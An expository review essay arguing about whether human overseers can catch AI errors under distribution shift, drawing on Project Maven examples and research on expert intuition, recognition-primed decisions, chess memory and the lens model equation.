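# Expert Intuition and Human Anomaly Detection in Situations Unfamiliar to AI

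## The argument for human overseers in unfamiliar situations

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people watch what an AI system does and step in when it goes wrong. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, call these tasks monitoring and intervening, and write that many fields now regard human oversight as a critical and perhaps final safeguard. The EU's AI Act requires providers to deliver high-risk systems in a form that lets overseers detect and address "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance" (European Commission, *Article 14*).

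Human oversight has several purposes, including fairness and accountability. One of the most common is to catch the failures that occur when a system operates in conditions unlike its training data. People expect a human to do better than the machine in those conditions, but this expectation is harder to justify than it looks, because human experts also learn from experience that doesn't cover every situation.

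### What it means to be off-distribution

Most current AI systems learn from examples. Engineers might collect a hundred thousand frames of drone video, have people label every vehicle in them, and run a training procedure that adjusts the system's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. This method relies on the assumption that later frames will come from the same statistical distribution as the labelled ones, with roughly the same mix of terrain, light, cameras and vehicles. A case unlike the training examples is called off-distribution, and a change between the training examples and the cases met in use is called a distribution shift.

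Safety engineers draw a further boundary, the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions for which they specify a system and argue that it is safe. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, point out that the two boundaries differ. For a car built for Europe, a Chinese road sign is outside the domain but a rare European sign is inside it, even though the training images may have included too few examples for the car's software to learn it. So a system can be off-distribution while doing the job its makers built it for.

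The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to run computer vision on drone footage. A hypothetical tank detector for such footage might be trained only on desert video. In the definitions below, which follow *Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents* (Liu, Robertson and colleagues, 2021), $x$ is an image and $y$ is its correct label.

In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between input and correct answer does not, so $P(x)$ differs between training and use while $P(y \mid x)$ stays the same. A tank in snow is still a tank, and anyone labelling the picture would still call it one, but the detector was never trained on images of snow-covered ground. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a history of Maven, told The Wire China in a 2026 interview that algorithms that had become good enough in the desert dropped to 30% accuracy or lower against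 the green of the Philippines. In Ukraine they could not recognise objects in snow. Retraining on new images brought accuracy back up, but it took time.

In a concept shift, the correct answer for the same input changes, so $P(y \mid x)$ changes while $P(x)$ does not. Suppose the detector also labels tanks as hostile or friendly, and every tank of one model in the training data belonged to the enemy. Then an ally starts to use the same model. An image of the ally's tank may be identical to one from training, but the correct label is now different. Nobody can discover this by studying the image more closely, because the image does not show that the ally now uses this model.

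The remaining possibility is a new class, a correct label that did not exist in the training set. Manson said that Maven's algorithms in Ukraine could not pick out tanks with their turrets blown off, so they could not assess battle damage. If a detector's labels include "tank" and "truck" but not "destroyed tank", it has no correct label for the wreck. Whether the wreck needs a new class depends on the task. Liu and colleagues give the example of a system that has learned "animal" from dogs and chickens and is then shown a tiger, which people may add to the old class or put in a new one. Someone counting vehicles can label the wreck a tank, but someone deciding whether to fire again needs a separate label for destroyed tanks.

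Terminology in this literature is inconsistent. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) treats new categories as a form of concept shift, *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) calls them semantic shift, and Hodge and colleagues use "label shift". Distinguishing the cases matters for human oversight because they require different things of the overseer. With snow, she only has to recognise what she already knows, whereas with the ally's tank she needs to have heard the news. A new class may require her to make sense of an object that she, like the AI, has never seen.

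### Four premises

Military writers often give the argument for an overseer in compressed form. Paul Scharre headed a chapter of CNAS's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a 2016 think-tank report, "The Human as Fail-Safe". In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, the Air Force official Luke Cropsey describes operators who second-guess the AI as a kind of safety net. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

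1. An AI system becomes unreliable when it is off-distribution.
2. A person overseeing it will notice.
3. The person's own judgment is still sound in that situation.
4. The person can act on that judgment in time.

There is good evidence that AI systems become unreliable when data differs from what they were trained on. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (2021) reports Major General Daniel Simpson's description of a test of an experimental target recogniser. It had learned from a sensor looking at a single missile from an oblique angle. When testers gave it data from another sensor, looking almost straight down at several missiles, it was right about 25% of the time but 90% confident. This is one general's account of one experimental program, but it fits what happened to Maven. The differences can also be ordinary. Jack Shanahan, the general who directed Maven,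 said in remarks carried by IBTimes UK that every real deployment differs a little from training, with more scrub or fewer buildings, for example, and that the first five days matter for adjusting the algorithm.

Still, an AI system can be right in off-distribution situations. Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, tested this in CartPole, a toy simulation in which a program pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. They changed the simulated gravity, the length of the pole and the strength of the push without updating the program's assumptions. The program did just as well as before over a wide range of changes and failed only near the physical limits, for instance when the push was too weak to counter gravity. An overseer who takes control at every sign of novelty will therefore override many correct decisions.

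Noticing an error is a separate problem, as the Air Force test suggests. A recogniser that is wrong three times in four at 90% confidence gives its overseer no warning, so she has to spot the error herself. Cropsey thinks operators can check the AI's work, provided the use is narrow enough that they still have "a fairly good intuition" of what the results should look like.

Suppose now that the system has just given a wrong answer. The chance that the overseer rescues the situation is

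$$P(\text{notices}) \times P(\text{judges soundly} \mid \text{notices}) \times P(\text{acts in time} \mid \text{notices and judges soundly}).$$

If each factor is 0.8, the product is 0.51. The 0.8s are invented, but the factors multiply whatever their real values are, so strong evidence for one can't make up for a low value of another. The product also leaves out the harm done when someone overrides a correct answer. Gaube and colleagues count errors introduced by oversight among the ways it fails.

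How sound an overseer's judgment must be depends on the decision she has to make. To call off a strike, she only needs to recognize that something is wrong, but if she must then choose the right target, she also has to identify it correctly. Stopping the machine is not a safe default when doing nothing would also lead to deaths, as when a missile is approaching a ship.

### When novelty disables the expert too

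Kahneman and Klein's *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) gives reason to doubt the premise that human judgment stays sound off-distribution. The two psychologists, who come from rival research traditions, treat skilled intuition as recognition: a situation matches patterns that the expert has stored from experience, and the match brings an answer to mind. Experts can develop such intuition only in a regular environment that they have had a real chance to learn. On this view, an expert has something like a training set of her own. The paper's example is a crew facing a fire in a skyscraper whose structural supports have unexpectedly lost some of their heat shielding. However many fires the crew have fought, they have had no opportunity to learn how that building behaves. They may still feel sure of themselves, because intuitions feel the same whether or not they come from skill.

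Klein gives a partial answer by counting the ability to recognise an anomalous situation as a mark of genuine expertise. The paper cites physicians who realise that a case fits no familiar category and begin a deliberate search for the diagnosis. If he is right, experts can notice anomalies even where their quick judgments fail. But a deliberate search is slow, so the problem then lies with the argument's premise about time.

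Human overseers can have very little time to judge each case. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Manson says that every US combatant command now uses the Maven Smart System, the targeting platform that grew out of Project Maven. GZERO Media (2026) reports from her account that the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before large language models and 5,000 with them, or one every 17 seconds around the clock. Many people share the work, but Manson also says that the ability to verify or cross-check is eroding.

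How much the challenge matters depends on who finds the case new. Liu and colleagues define novelty relative to an agent, so an object may be novel to one agent and familiar to another. For oversight, it helps to ask whether a case is novel to the AI, to the human overseer, or to everyone.

The argument for a human overseer is strongest when a situation is new to the machine but familiar to the person, as snow was new to Maven's detector but familiar to nearly all soldiers. Bloomberg figures, which the Kyiv Independent relayed in *NYT Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields*, are consistent with this. Soldiers identified tanks correctly 84% of the time and Maven about 60%, with Maven falling to 30% in snow. The comparison doesn't include the soldiers' score in the same snow, which would test the argument more directly. Manson says that the Maven team struggled to test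 their algorithms partly because they had no human baseline.

A case can also be new to the person on duty but familiar to others in her profession. An analyst who has spent her career on desert footage may do badly with jungle footage, while a colleague has watched it for years. The remedy is to pass the case to the colleague, provided that the analyst knows she lacks the relevant expertise. Kahneman and Klein think some professions are good at recognizing such limits. Weather forecasters, for example, know that forecasters elsewhere understand the conditions there better.

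When a case is new to everyone, as the damaged skyscraper may have been, no colleague can help. People may still reason their way to a good answer, but having seen such a case before is no longer a reason to trust them. In war, an opponent has a strong incentive to create such cases.

An overseer's ability to notice an anomaly also depends on the information she receives. Boult and colleagues distinguish novelty in the world from novelty in what an agent observes. The CartPole program, for example, receives the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rate of turn, but not the strength of gravity. An overseer who sees the battlefield only through the video feed that the AI processes has the same gaps in her view as the AI, however experienced she is.

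### Two traditions in the study of expert judgment

Psychologists were arguing about when to trust experts long before anyone proposed them as overseers of AI. Naturalistic decision making (NDM) is the study of how experienced people decide under time pressure and uncertainty in real settings. It grew out of research on chess masters and a study of fireground commanders that Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco published in 1986. The commanders usually came up with a single option, which was usually all they needed, rather than comparing two as the researchers had expected. The field took shape after the USS Vincennes, one of the most technologically advanced ships in the US Navy, shot down an Iranian airliner by mistake in 1988. The Navy responded with a research programme on decisions under stress, and in 1989 about 30 researchers who studied firefighters, nuclear plant controllers, officers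 and others met to compare findings. NDM researchers do study failures, but their fieldwork is mostly meant to learn what good practitioners know.

Heuristics and biases (HB), the research tradition that studies systematic errors in intuitive judgment, started from much less favorable evidence about experts. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, with simple statistical formulas at predicting outcomes such as academic success or violence. The formulas were more accurate in almost every study, even though they used only part of the information the clinicians had. Kahneman read Meehl's book in 1955, while he was assessing candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt he understood the candidates and could tell how well they would do. Feedback from the training school showed that the assessments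 had almost no predictive value, but the feeling persisted. He later called it the illusion of validity.

Kahneman and Klein began their joint paper expecting to disagree on many points and found that they mostly agreed, including on when a formula should replace a person. They accept five conditions that NDM researchers had stressed:

- confidence that the list of variables is adequate
- a reliable and measurable criterion for the right answer
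- a body of similar cases
- a benefit that justifies the cost
- a low likelihood that changing conditions will make the algorithm obsolete

The last of these conditions concerns distribution shift, though they were discussing statistical formulas and loan scoring rather than neural networks. The tank detector stops meeting this condition as soon as the war moves north. Military systems can also lack enough similar cases, since pictures of Russian surface-to-air missiles are much harder to collect than pictures of pedestrians.

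Even where the conditions hold, Kahneman and Klein insist that people continuously monitor an algorithm's performance and any relevant changes in the environment. They cite no study showing that people do this well, and the research they do cite at that point concerns automation bias, the tendency of operators to become passive and less vigilant once an algorithm is in charge. By their own account of expertise, a supervisor who has rarely watched an algorithm break has also had little chance to learn the skill of recognizing which changes in the world will break it.

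## How experts decide by recognition

Kahneman and Klein hold that skilled intuition is recognition. Klein's recognition-primed decision (RPD) model, which he developed from interviews with fire officers, describes how recognition leads to action. An expert recognises a situation, considers the first plausible action and tests it by imagining how it would go. The model is one of nine that Lipshitz (1993) reviewed in *Decision Making in Action* to describe how people decide in realistic settings.

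### From cues to action

A commander arrives at a four-storey apartment building after a report of fire in the basement. He sees no smoke from outside, and in the basement he finds flames climbing the laundry chute. These cues (observable features that carry information about the situation) match a pattern he knows, a fire in a vertical shaft that has just started. Klein calls such a pattern a prototype. It blends many earlier fires, and commanders could rarely name a single past incident they had reasoned from.

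In his own chapter of the book, Klein describes four things that an expert gets from a match:

- **Plausible goals.** The commander believes he has time to put the fire out, so he doesn't evacuate the building.
- **Relevant cues.** He needs to know how far up the chute the flames have climbed. The front stairway is of no interest.
- **Expectancies.** His crews should be able to get above the fire before it spreads.
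- **A typical action.** He sends teams with hoses to the first and second floors.

If there is time, the expert imagines carrying out the action before giving the order. Klein calls this mental simulation. If the expert foresees a problem, he tries to fix the plan, and if he can't, he moves on to the next most typical action. He chooses the first one that should work, without asking whether it is the best. This means he always has an action ready, whereas a commander who compared all his options would have no answer until he finished.

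*Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) describes a rescue in which the officer evaluated several options in turn. A semi-conscious woman was hanging face down on the supports of a road sign at a highway overpass, while two firefighters held her arms and legs. The officer first thought of the standard harness, which snaps on from the front. He imagined his crew turning her over to attach it and saw that this would endanger all of them. Attaching it from behind would strain her back. He next considered a strap, also standard equipment, but it had the same drawbacks, and he couldn't think of a way to adapt it that was simple enough to explain to his crew. Then he remembered the belts that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which fasten easily from behind, and he ordered one. All this took less than a minute, and he never compared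 two options with each other.

The belt was a poor choice, however. It was made to fit a sturdy firefighter in a protective coat, so the woman slipped through it and fell, luckily into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. The officer realised only afterwards that he could have tied a rope to her wrists. He hadn't thought of it because crews no longer saw rope as a main rescue tool.

Klein's diagram of the model has three versions. In the simplest, the expert recognises the situation and acts at once. In another, he evaluates an action before taking it, as in the overpass rescue. In the most complex, the situation is unclear, so he looks for more information and reassesses. Later accounts of the model treat this diagnosis as a separate variation. At a fire in a plastics factory, for example, the commander trained his hoses on the smoke at the front and waited for it to turn whitish, as it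 should within 30 to 60 seconds if the water is reaching the base of the fire. It didn't, so he concluded that the fire was burning further inside. The crew he sent to the roof reported that one section felt spongy. Because any roof can feel spongy to someone inexperienced, he climbed up to check, then ordered everyone off.

### The fireground study

Klein and colleagues interviewed 26 officers with an average of 23 years' experience, mostly about incidents that had tested them as commanders. Each officer described the incident from beginning to end, and the interviewers then went back over it to build a timeline and ask about his decisions. They collected 32 incidents, 29 of them fires.

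The researchers defined a decision point as a moment when the commander could have done something else. This was awkward to apply because the commanders rarely thought they had decided anything. Most could name no alternative, so the interviewers asked what a novice might unwisely try, and sometimes suggested options themselves. They counted a decision point wherever they could find at least two options.

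The researchers identified 156 decision points. At 127 of these, or 81%, the commander had matched the situation to something familiar, nearly always a prototype, and acted on that match. At 18, he had compared options, usually on a single criterion such as safety or speed. At the remaining 11, the situation was unfamiliar and he had to construct a course of action.

The 81% is the highest figure in this line of research. Klein's chapter sets it, rounded to 80%, beside the results of later studies:

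| Decision makers | Decision points | Share handled by recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Urban fireground commanders (the original study) | 156 | 80% |
| Expert fireground commanders | 48 | 58% |
| Novice fireground commanders | 33 | 46% |
| Wildfire command teams | 110 | 51% |
| Tank platoon leaders | 55 | 42% |
| Design engineers | 51 | 60% |

Part of the drop comes from what the researchers counted. The original study included trivial decisions, while the second fireground study kept only nonroutine command decisions. The researchers also coded a decision as analytical if there was any sign that someone had contrasted two options, even briefly, which lowered the share credited to recognition. So recognition is common even in hard cases, but in some groups it accounts for about half of decisions or fewer.

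The novices' 46% differs from the experts' figure by only 12 percentage points, and with so few decision points, that gap could easily be chance. Acting on the first option that comes to mind is therefore no proof of skill. Experts should stand out because their first option is a good one, but the original study can't establish this, because Klein and colleagues studied how the commanders decided and didn't assess whether they were right.

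### What chess players remember

Lipshitz notes that models of this kind rely on high-level terms such as "matching" and need a more specific account of the process. Research on chess partly provides one. Chess also has an objective measure of skill, the Elo rating, which depends on a player's results against other rated players. In the 1940s, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that grandmasters quickly identify the most promising moves, whereas mediocre players often don't consider the best moves at all. Stronger players consider about as many moves as weaker players do.

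De Groot also showed players a position for a few seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. *Skill in Chess* (Simon and Chase, 1973) reports that masters did nearly as well as grandmasters on this task. Players one class below master replaced about 72% of the pieces, good amateurs about half, and novices about a third. When Simon and Chase put the same pieces on random squares, everyone from master to novice recalled only three or four. A master's memory for chess therefore seems to depend on patterns that recur in real games.

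Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, tried to find where one pattern ends and the next begins. They had three players, from novice to master, copy one position in plain view and rebuild another from memory. They used the players' glances at the board and long pauses to mark the boundaries between groups of pieces. These groups are called chunks, and a player stores and retrieves each one as a unit. Chase and Simon estimated that a master knows 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, which take about ten years of serious play to learn. But when Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Templates in Chess Memory*, showed players up to five boards in succession, the experts recalled more pieces than the original chunking theory predicts.

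Psychology textbooks adopted the finding that stronger chess players recall random positions no better than weaker ones, but it was slightly wrong. In *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, Gobet and Simon (1996) gathered 13 experiments and found that the strongest group recalled more pieces than the weakest in 12. The exception was Chase and Simon's experiment, which had only one master. Most of the experiments had been too small to detect the difference, which is about one extra piece for every 400 Elo points, compared with about five for positions from real games.

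Masters probably recall more of a random board than weaker players because a few familiar clusters turn up by chance, and a player with more chunks in memory will notice more of them. As its store of chunks grew, a computer simulation behaved in the same way. This explanation is better than more frequent guessing, because masters in Gobet and Simon's data placed no more wrong pieces than weaker players did. Gobet and Waters, in *The Role of Constraints in Expert Memory*, still found an effect of skill among 36 players after randomising which pieces appeared as well as where they stood.

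Experts' small advantage in recalling random material isn't limited to chess. In *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, Sala and Gobet (2016) looked at music, programming, sports and other fields, and found that experts recalled more than novices in 49 of 55 experiments. The correlation between expertise and recall was 0.41, which fell to 0.29 after they corrected for weak results being less likely to be published.

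About four-fifths of the master's advantage in recall therefore disappears when a position lacks the structure of a real game, and what remains comes largely from fragments that are still familiar. The stored patterns also seem quite specific. *Recall of random and distorted chess positions* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) found that players remembered positions less well in mirror image, even though the pieces keep much the same relations to one another. These experiments measure memory rather than the quality of decisions, and few real situations are as disordered as a shuffled board. An unusual fire, for example, still spreads upwards. But the experiments support the idea that an expert's quick grasp of a situation depends on its resemblance to earlier ones.

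In 1992, Herbert Simon drew on this work to define intuition as "nothing more and nothing less than recognition," a definition Kahneman and Klein adopt. The RPD model adds a deliberate step, mental simulation, so Klein describes a decision as primed by recognition but not fully determined by it.

### No match and false match

Sometimes an expert finds no match. One winter a tank ruptured at a rural pumping station for oil and natural gas, and the oil burned in flames more than 50 feet high. The site had no water and very little foam. Fire companies came from six small towns, and none of them had seen anything like it. They spent two days without a workable plan and took the third day off to think. Eventually they brought in consultants who had fought fires of that size and saw immediately what to do. The fire took a week to contain.

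Klein and colleagues counted this fire as three of their 32 incidents. They coded 10 of its 22 decision points as matches, compared with 117 of the 134 in the other incidents. The chiefs had become novices but were aware of it. Their commander said, "Our heads were like stone."

A false match gives no such warning. The commander at the apartment building recognised the right kind of fire but misjudged how far it had spread. His crews went up to get above it and found it had already passed them. When he returned to the front of the building, he saw smoke under the eaves, pictured the flames reaching the fourth floor and spreading along the hall, and switched to search and rescue. Until then he had everything a correct match would have given him, including a sensible goal and an obvious action.

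His mistake also affected what he looked for, because once he had recognised a shaft fire that he could contain, he saw no reason to go on walking round the building. Mental simulation couldn't correct the mistake, because an expert imagines his action in the situation he believes he is in. He can foresee that a harness will strain someone's back, but not that the fire is two floors higher than he thinks. He discovered the error when events violated his expectancies, which is how the model allows for a wrong assessment to be detected, and he still had time to change his plan.

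In 1973 an Israeli general had to decide what to do about an aircraft that had strayed off course. At first he was willing to treat it as a commercial flight, but then it seemed to prepare to land and turned away to the west. He tried to imagine how a legitimate pilot could do this in good faith, found no plausible story, and had the plane forced down. It was a Libyan airliner, and more than 100 people died. Klein uses the case as an example of recognitional decision making and writes that even in retrospect it is hard to specify a better strategy. That seems too generous, because the general treated his failure to think of an innocent explanation as evidence that none existed, and this inference was only as reliable as his knowledge of what confused airline pilots do.

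### How far to trust the interviews

The fireground study depends on officers' memories, and they may have forgotten details, since 13 of the 32 incidents were more than a year old. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson also argued from laboratory studies that people often cannot report what influenced their own responses. A commander who recalls only one course of action may therefore describe his conscious thoughts accurately but be wrong about how he arrived at that action.

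In response to the charge that the interviewers led the officers' answers, Klein and colleagues say they asked what officers had seen, heard and thought at particular moments, never simply why they had acted. They also pressed for comparisons between options first and asked for other descriptions only when they got none, so an officer who wanted to please them would have reported more deliberation. This answers the charge well, but it doesn't rule out comparisons that happen too quickly to notice. Klein admits this in his chapter and puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks such comparisons took place. The 1988 report is more modest and presents the interviews as a source of hypotheses rather than firm evidence for the model.

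The team did not formally check whether different coders would agree, because each incident took three to seven hours to code. Later researchers in the same programme did check, and found agreement of 87 to 94%. However consistently the interviews were coded, the officers could still have misremembered the incidents.

NDM researchers mostly rely on peers to judge who is an expert. A fire captain counts as one if colleagues say that a fire would have spread less with him in charge. Kahneman and Klein accept peer judgment where the consensus reflects real performance, and it can separate good commanders from mediocre ones with the same experience. But it is a lower standard than Meehl's, because someone can do better than every novice and still do worse than a simple formula.

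The choice of incidents probably makes the experts look better than they are as well. The interview guide invited stories about mistakes, but the researchers classed only 5 of the 32 incidents as disappointments. People may remember their successes better or prefer to talk about them. Any such collection would also miss cases where a commander misread the fire but still put it out, because the commander would remember those as good decisions.

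In reply, NDM researchers point out that they chose difficult incidents, which should have involved more deliberation than ordinary ones. Later studies also relied less on memory. Klein's group observed a wildfire operation with 4,000 crew members as it happened, and Calderwood, Crandall and Baynes studied commanders in simulated fires (*Protocol Analysis of Expert/Novice Command Decision Making during Simulated Fire Ground Incidents*).

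Interviews can also produce claims that other people can check. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but couldn't at first explain how. Researchers went through specific cases with the nurses and identified a range of cues. Some were absent from the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at a different hospital confirmed the findings.

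Researchers have also tested the model in the laboratory. To show that it is open to controlled testing, Kahneman and Klein cite a 1995 experiment by Klein and others on the options that skilled chess players generate, and a 2003 experiment by Johnson and Raab on taking the first option that comes to mind. They don't discuss the results of either. De Groot's grandmasters are better evidence that experts start from good options, since their skill doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of them. But chess is an odd place to test how experts cope with the unfamiliar because, according to Kahneman and Klein, it is one of the few activities in which a master never meets a genuinely new challenge.

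## Regular environments and feedback as conditions of valid intuition

Chess is well suited to developing intuition because the pieces always move in the same ways and every game ends in a clear result. Kahneman and Klein state two conditions for skilled intuition that chess meets and many professions don't. The environment must offer valid cues to the situation, and the person must have had an adequate opportunity to learn them.

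### Validity and practice

An environment has high validity if objectively identifiable cues have stable relations to later events or to the outcomes of possible actions. The expert doesn't need to be able to name the cues. A child can tell dogs from cats without knowing how she does it, but she couldn't learn to if the animals looked the same. A building that is about to collapse in a fire very probably shows some early sign of it. But if public information predicted tomorrow's share price, traders would already have acted on it and the price would have moved today. Kahneman and Klein therefore trust an experienced fire commander's feeling about a building more than a trader's feeling about a stock.

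It can take years to find out how valid an environment is. When the psychologist Philip Tetlock began studying experts' long-term forecasts of political and economic events, it wasn't obvious how well they would do. Fifteen years later it was clear that they did no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein blame the environment, arguing that large historical developments are too complex to forecast. In their example, the twentieth century would surely have been very different if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, but nobody can say how.

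The argument is circular if we infer that the environment has low validity from the experts' failure and then use low validity to explain that failure. It needs a measure of validity that doesn't depend on how well experts perform. The lens model equation, which psychologists have used since the 1960s, provides one.

Kahneman and Klein class poker and warfare as environments that are both highly valid and substantially uncertain. A good poker player loses many hands, but she still makes better bets than a bad player because the odds are stable and she has learned to judge them. Uncertainty does make learning slower. It takes about 400 tries before the difference between a bet that wins 55% of the time and one that wins 50% exceeds two standard errors. A poker player can play 400 hands in a few long sessions, but no officer will fight 400 battles. Kahneman and Klein also offer no evidence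 that warfare is as regular as poker.

How much practice people need varies widely. A child learns to recognise dogs from far fewer than thousands of examples, while Chase and Simon's work on chess led to an estimate that a master needs 10,000 hours. Some of the practice can be imaginary, since fire commanders also learn by thinking and talking about fires they never fought. However much they practise, Kahneman and Klein say people need feedback that is rapid and unequivocal. Intelligence analysts may get ample feedback on their short-term judgments, but feedback on their long-term ones is delayed, sparse and ambiguous, so short-term successes can make them overconfident about the long term. People can also learn the wrong lesson from practice when the feedback is misleading, as it is in what Hogarth calls a wicked learning environment.

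Kahneman and Klein write that when an environment provides valid cues and good feedback, people with enough talent will eventually develop skill. Their own example of baseball scouts fits this claim badly. They say that scouts had ample opportunity to learn to judge players, yet neglected important variables and paid too much attention to a player's appearance. Perhaps the opportunity was inadequate because scouts waited years to see how prospects turned out and learned little about the ones they rejected. But if we only discover that the opportunity was inadequate when the skill fails to appear, we can't use the condition to decide in advance whom to trust.

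### Shanteau's two lists

In 1992 the psychologist James Shanteau reviewed evidence on which professions develop expertise. Kahneman and Klein report that he found it in livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters and insurance analysts. He found poor performance among experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts.

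Shanteau then looked for features of the work that separated the two groups. The professions that did well had more predictable outcomes, more experience of the task and better feedback. They also tended to judge things that don't change during examination, such as a sample of grain. Most of the professions that did poorly have to predict what people will do, often far in the future. Shanteau drew these conditions from lists he had already sorted, so the lists don't independently test them.

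Photo interpreters and intelligence analysts appear on opposite lists, although both may work on the same image. Identifying a vehicle in a still photograph involves a fixed object and an answer that someone can often check. Judging what the vehicle's crew intends to do is much more like a clinical psychologist's work. An overseer of a targeting system may have to do both within a minute, and her skill at recognising vehicles doesn't make her a good judge of intentions.

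Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. Auditors, for example, may be good with "hard" data such as accounts receivable but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise, meaning skill in some tasks of a profession and none in others, and they think it is the rule. So the two conditions apply to individual tasks, and an overseer's expertise should be judged task by task.

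### The lens model equation

The psychologist Egon Brunswik developed the lens model, which treats a person's judgment and the true outcome as two functions of the same cues. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) illustrates the model with a study by Hillel Einhorn, in which physicians judged the severity of patients' Hodgkin's disease from biopsy slides. The cues were features of the slides, and Einhorn compared the physicians' judgments with how many months the patients survived.

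Call the cues $X_1, \dots, X_k$, the outcome $Y_e$ and the judgment $Y_s$. A researcher fits a linear regression to each:

$$Y_e = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \beta_{e,j} X_j + \varepsilon_e, \qquad Y_s = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \beta_{s,j} X_j + \varepsilon_s$$

The weights $\beta_{e,j}$ describe how the cues relate to survival, and the weights $\beta_{s,j}$ describe how the physician uses them. The errors $\varepsilon_e$ and $\varepsilon_s$ are whatever the linear formulas leave over. The physician's accuracy $r_a$, which is the correlation between judgment and outcome, is then

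$$r_a = G R_e R_s + C\sqrt{(1-R_e^2)(1-R_s^2)}$$

- $R_e$ is the predictability of the environment, or how closely the best linear formula tracks the outcome.
- $R_s$ is consistency, or how closely a linear formula reproduces the physician's own judgments.
- $G$ is matching, the correlation between the two formulas' predictions. It is high if the physician weights the cues much as the environment does.
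- $C$ is the correlation between the two sets of errors. It is positive if the physician has picked up something real that the linear formulas miss, such as a cue the researcher didn't list or a combination of features that matters only when they occur together.

The equation has only two parts because a regression's errors are uncorrelated with every cue in it, and therefore with anything the formulas predict. So judgment and outcome can agree only through the two formulas or through the two sets of errors.

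Some invented cases show how the parts combine:

| Case | $G$ | $R_e$ | $R_s$ | $C$ | $r_a$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled judge in a regular environment | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.73 |
| Same judge in an irregular environment | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Judge whose knowledge no longer fits | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Judge who knows more than the formula | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.62 |

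The two judges at 0.24 are equally inaccurate but need different remedies. The judge in the irregular environment already uses the cues about as well as anyone could, so more training won't help much. The judge whose knowledge no longer fits the environment can relearn it, because it is as predictable as ever. Suppose builders switch to floors that collapse without first becoming spongy, but how long the fire has burned now predicts collapse as well as sponginess did. Fire commanders who still test the floor with their feet would have a low $G$, even though the environment is as regular as before.

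Distinguishing these two cases requires more than the judge's accuracy. It requires collecting outcomes under the new conditions and refitting the environment's formula to them. This is hard soon after conditions change, because few outcomes are available, yet that is when an overseer most needs to know whether her experience still applies.

The equation also predicts the accuracy of a formula that copies the judge. This model of the judge applies her weights with perfect consistency, so $R_s$ becomes 1, the term with $C$ disappears and the accuracy is $G R_e$. Psychologists call replacing the judge with her model bootstrapping. For the last judge in the table, the model scores $0.9 \times 0.6 = 0.54$, which is 0.08 below her own score. Without her extra knowledge she would score 0.43, and she needs a $C$ above 0.225 to beat the model.

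A model built from a person's judgments is usually more accurate than that person. Lewis Goldberg reported in 1970 on 29 clinicians who diagnosed patients as psychotic or neurotic from personality test profiles. He built a model of each clinician's judgments, then compared the two on a new set of cases. The models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians. Kahneman and Klein write that the only plausible explanation is that human judgments are noisy, and that the noise substantially reduces their validity.

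Low values of $R_s$ and $R_e$ are easy to overinterpret. A physician who follows a strict but nonlinear rule will get a low $R_s$ even if she never contradicts herself. A low $R_e$ may mean that the world is irregular, but it can also mean that the researcher left out the best cue. So $R_e$ measures validity independently of the experts' accuracy, as the argument about Tetlock's forecasters requires, but it can only set a lower limit. The environment must be valid if a formula predicts the outcome well, but it may also be valid when a formula fails, because a better one might succeed.

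### How accurate judges are on average

Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, pooled five decades of lens model studies. This working paper covers 259 task environments and nearly 320,000 judgments, and the journal version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covers 249 environments. The averages in the working paper were:

| Judges | Environments | $r_a$ | $G$ | $R_e$ | $R_s$ | $C$ | Model of the judge |
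|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 200 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0.67 |
| Some training | 29 | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.09 | 0.61 |
| Experts | 27 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.51 |
| All | 259 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.64 |

The average $C$ of 0.05 suggests that people know almost nothing that a linear formula misses. With the overall averages in the equation, $C$ adds only about 0.02 to accuracy. But the average $C$ is partly an assumption. Many of the laboratory papers gave no value for $C$, and Karelaia and Hogarth set it to zero there because of how the experimenters had generated the data. If an experimenter generates the outcomes from two or three numbers on a card, participants can't know anything relevant beyond those numbers.

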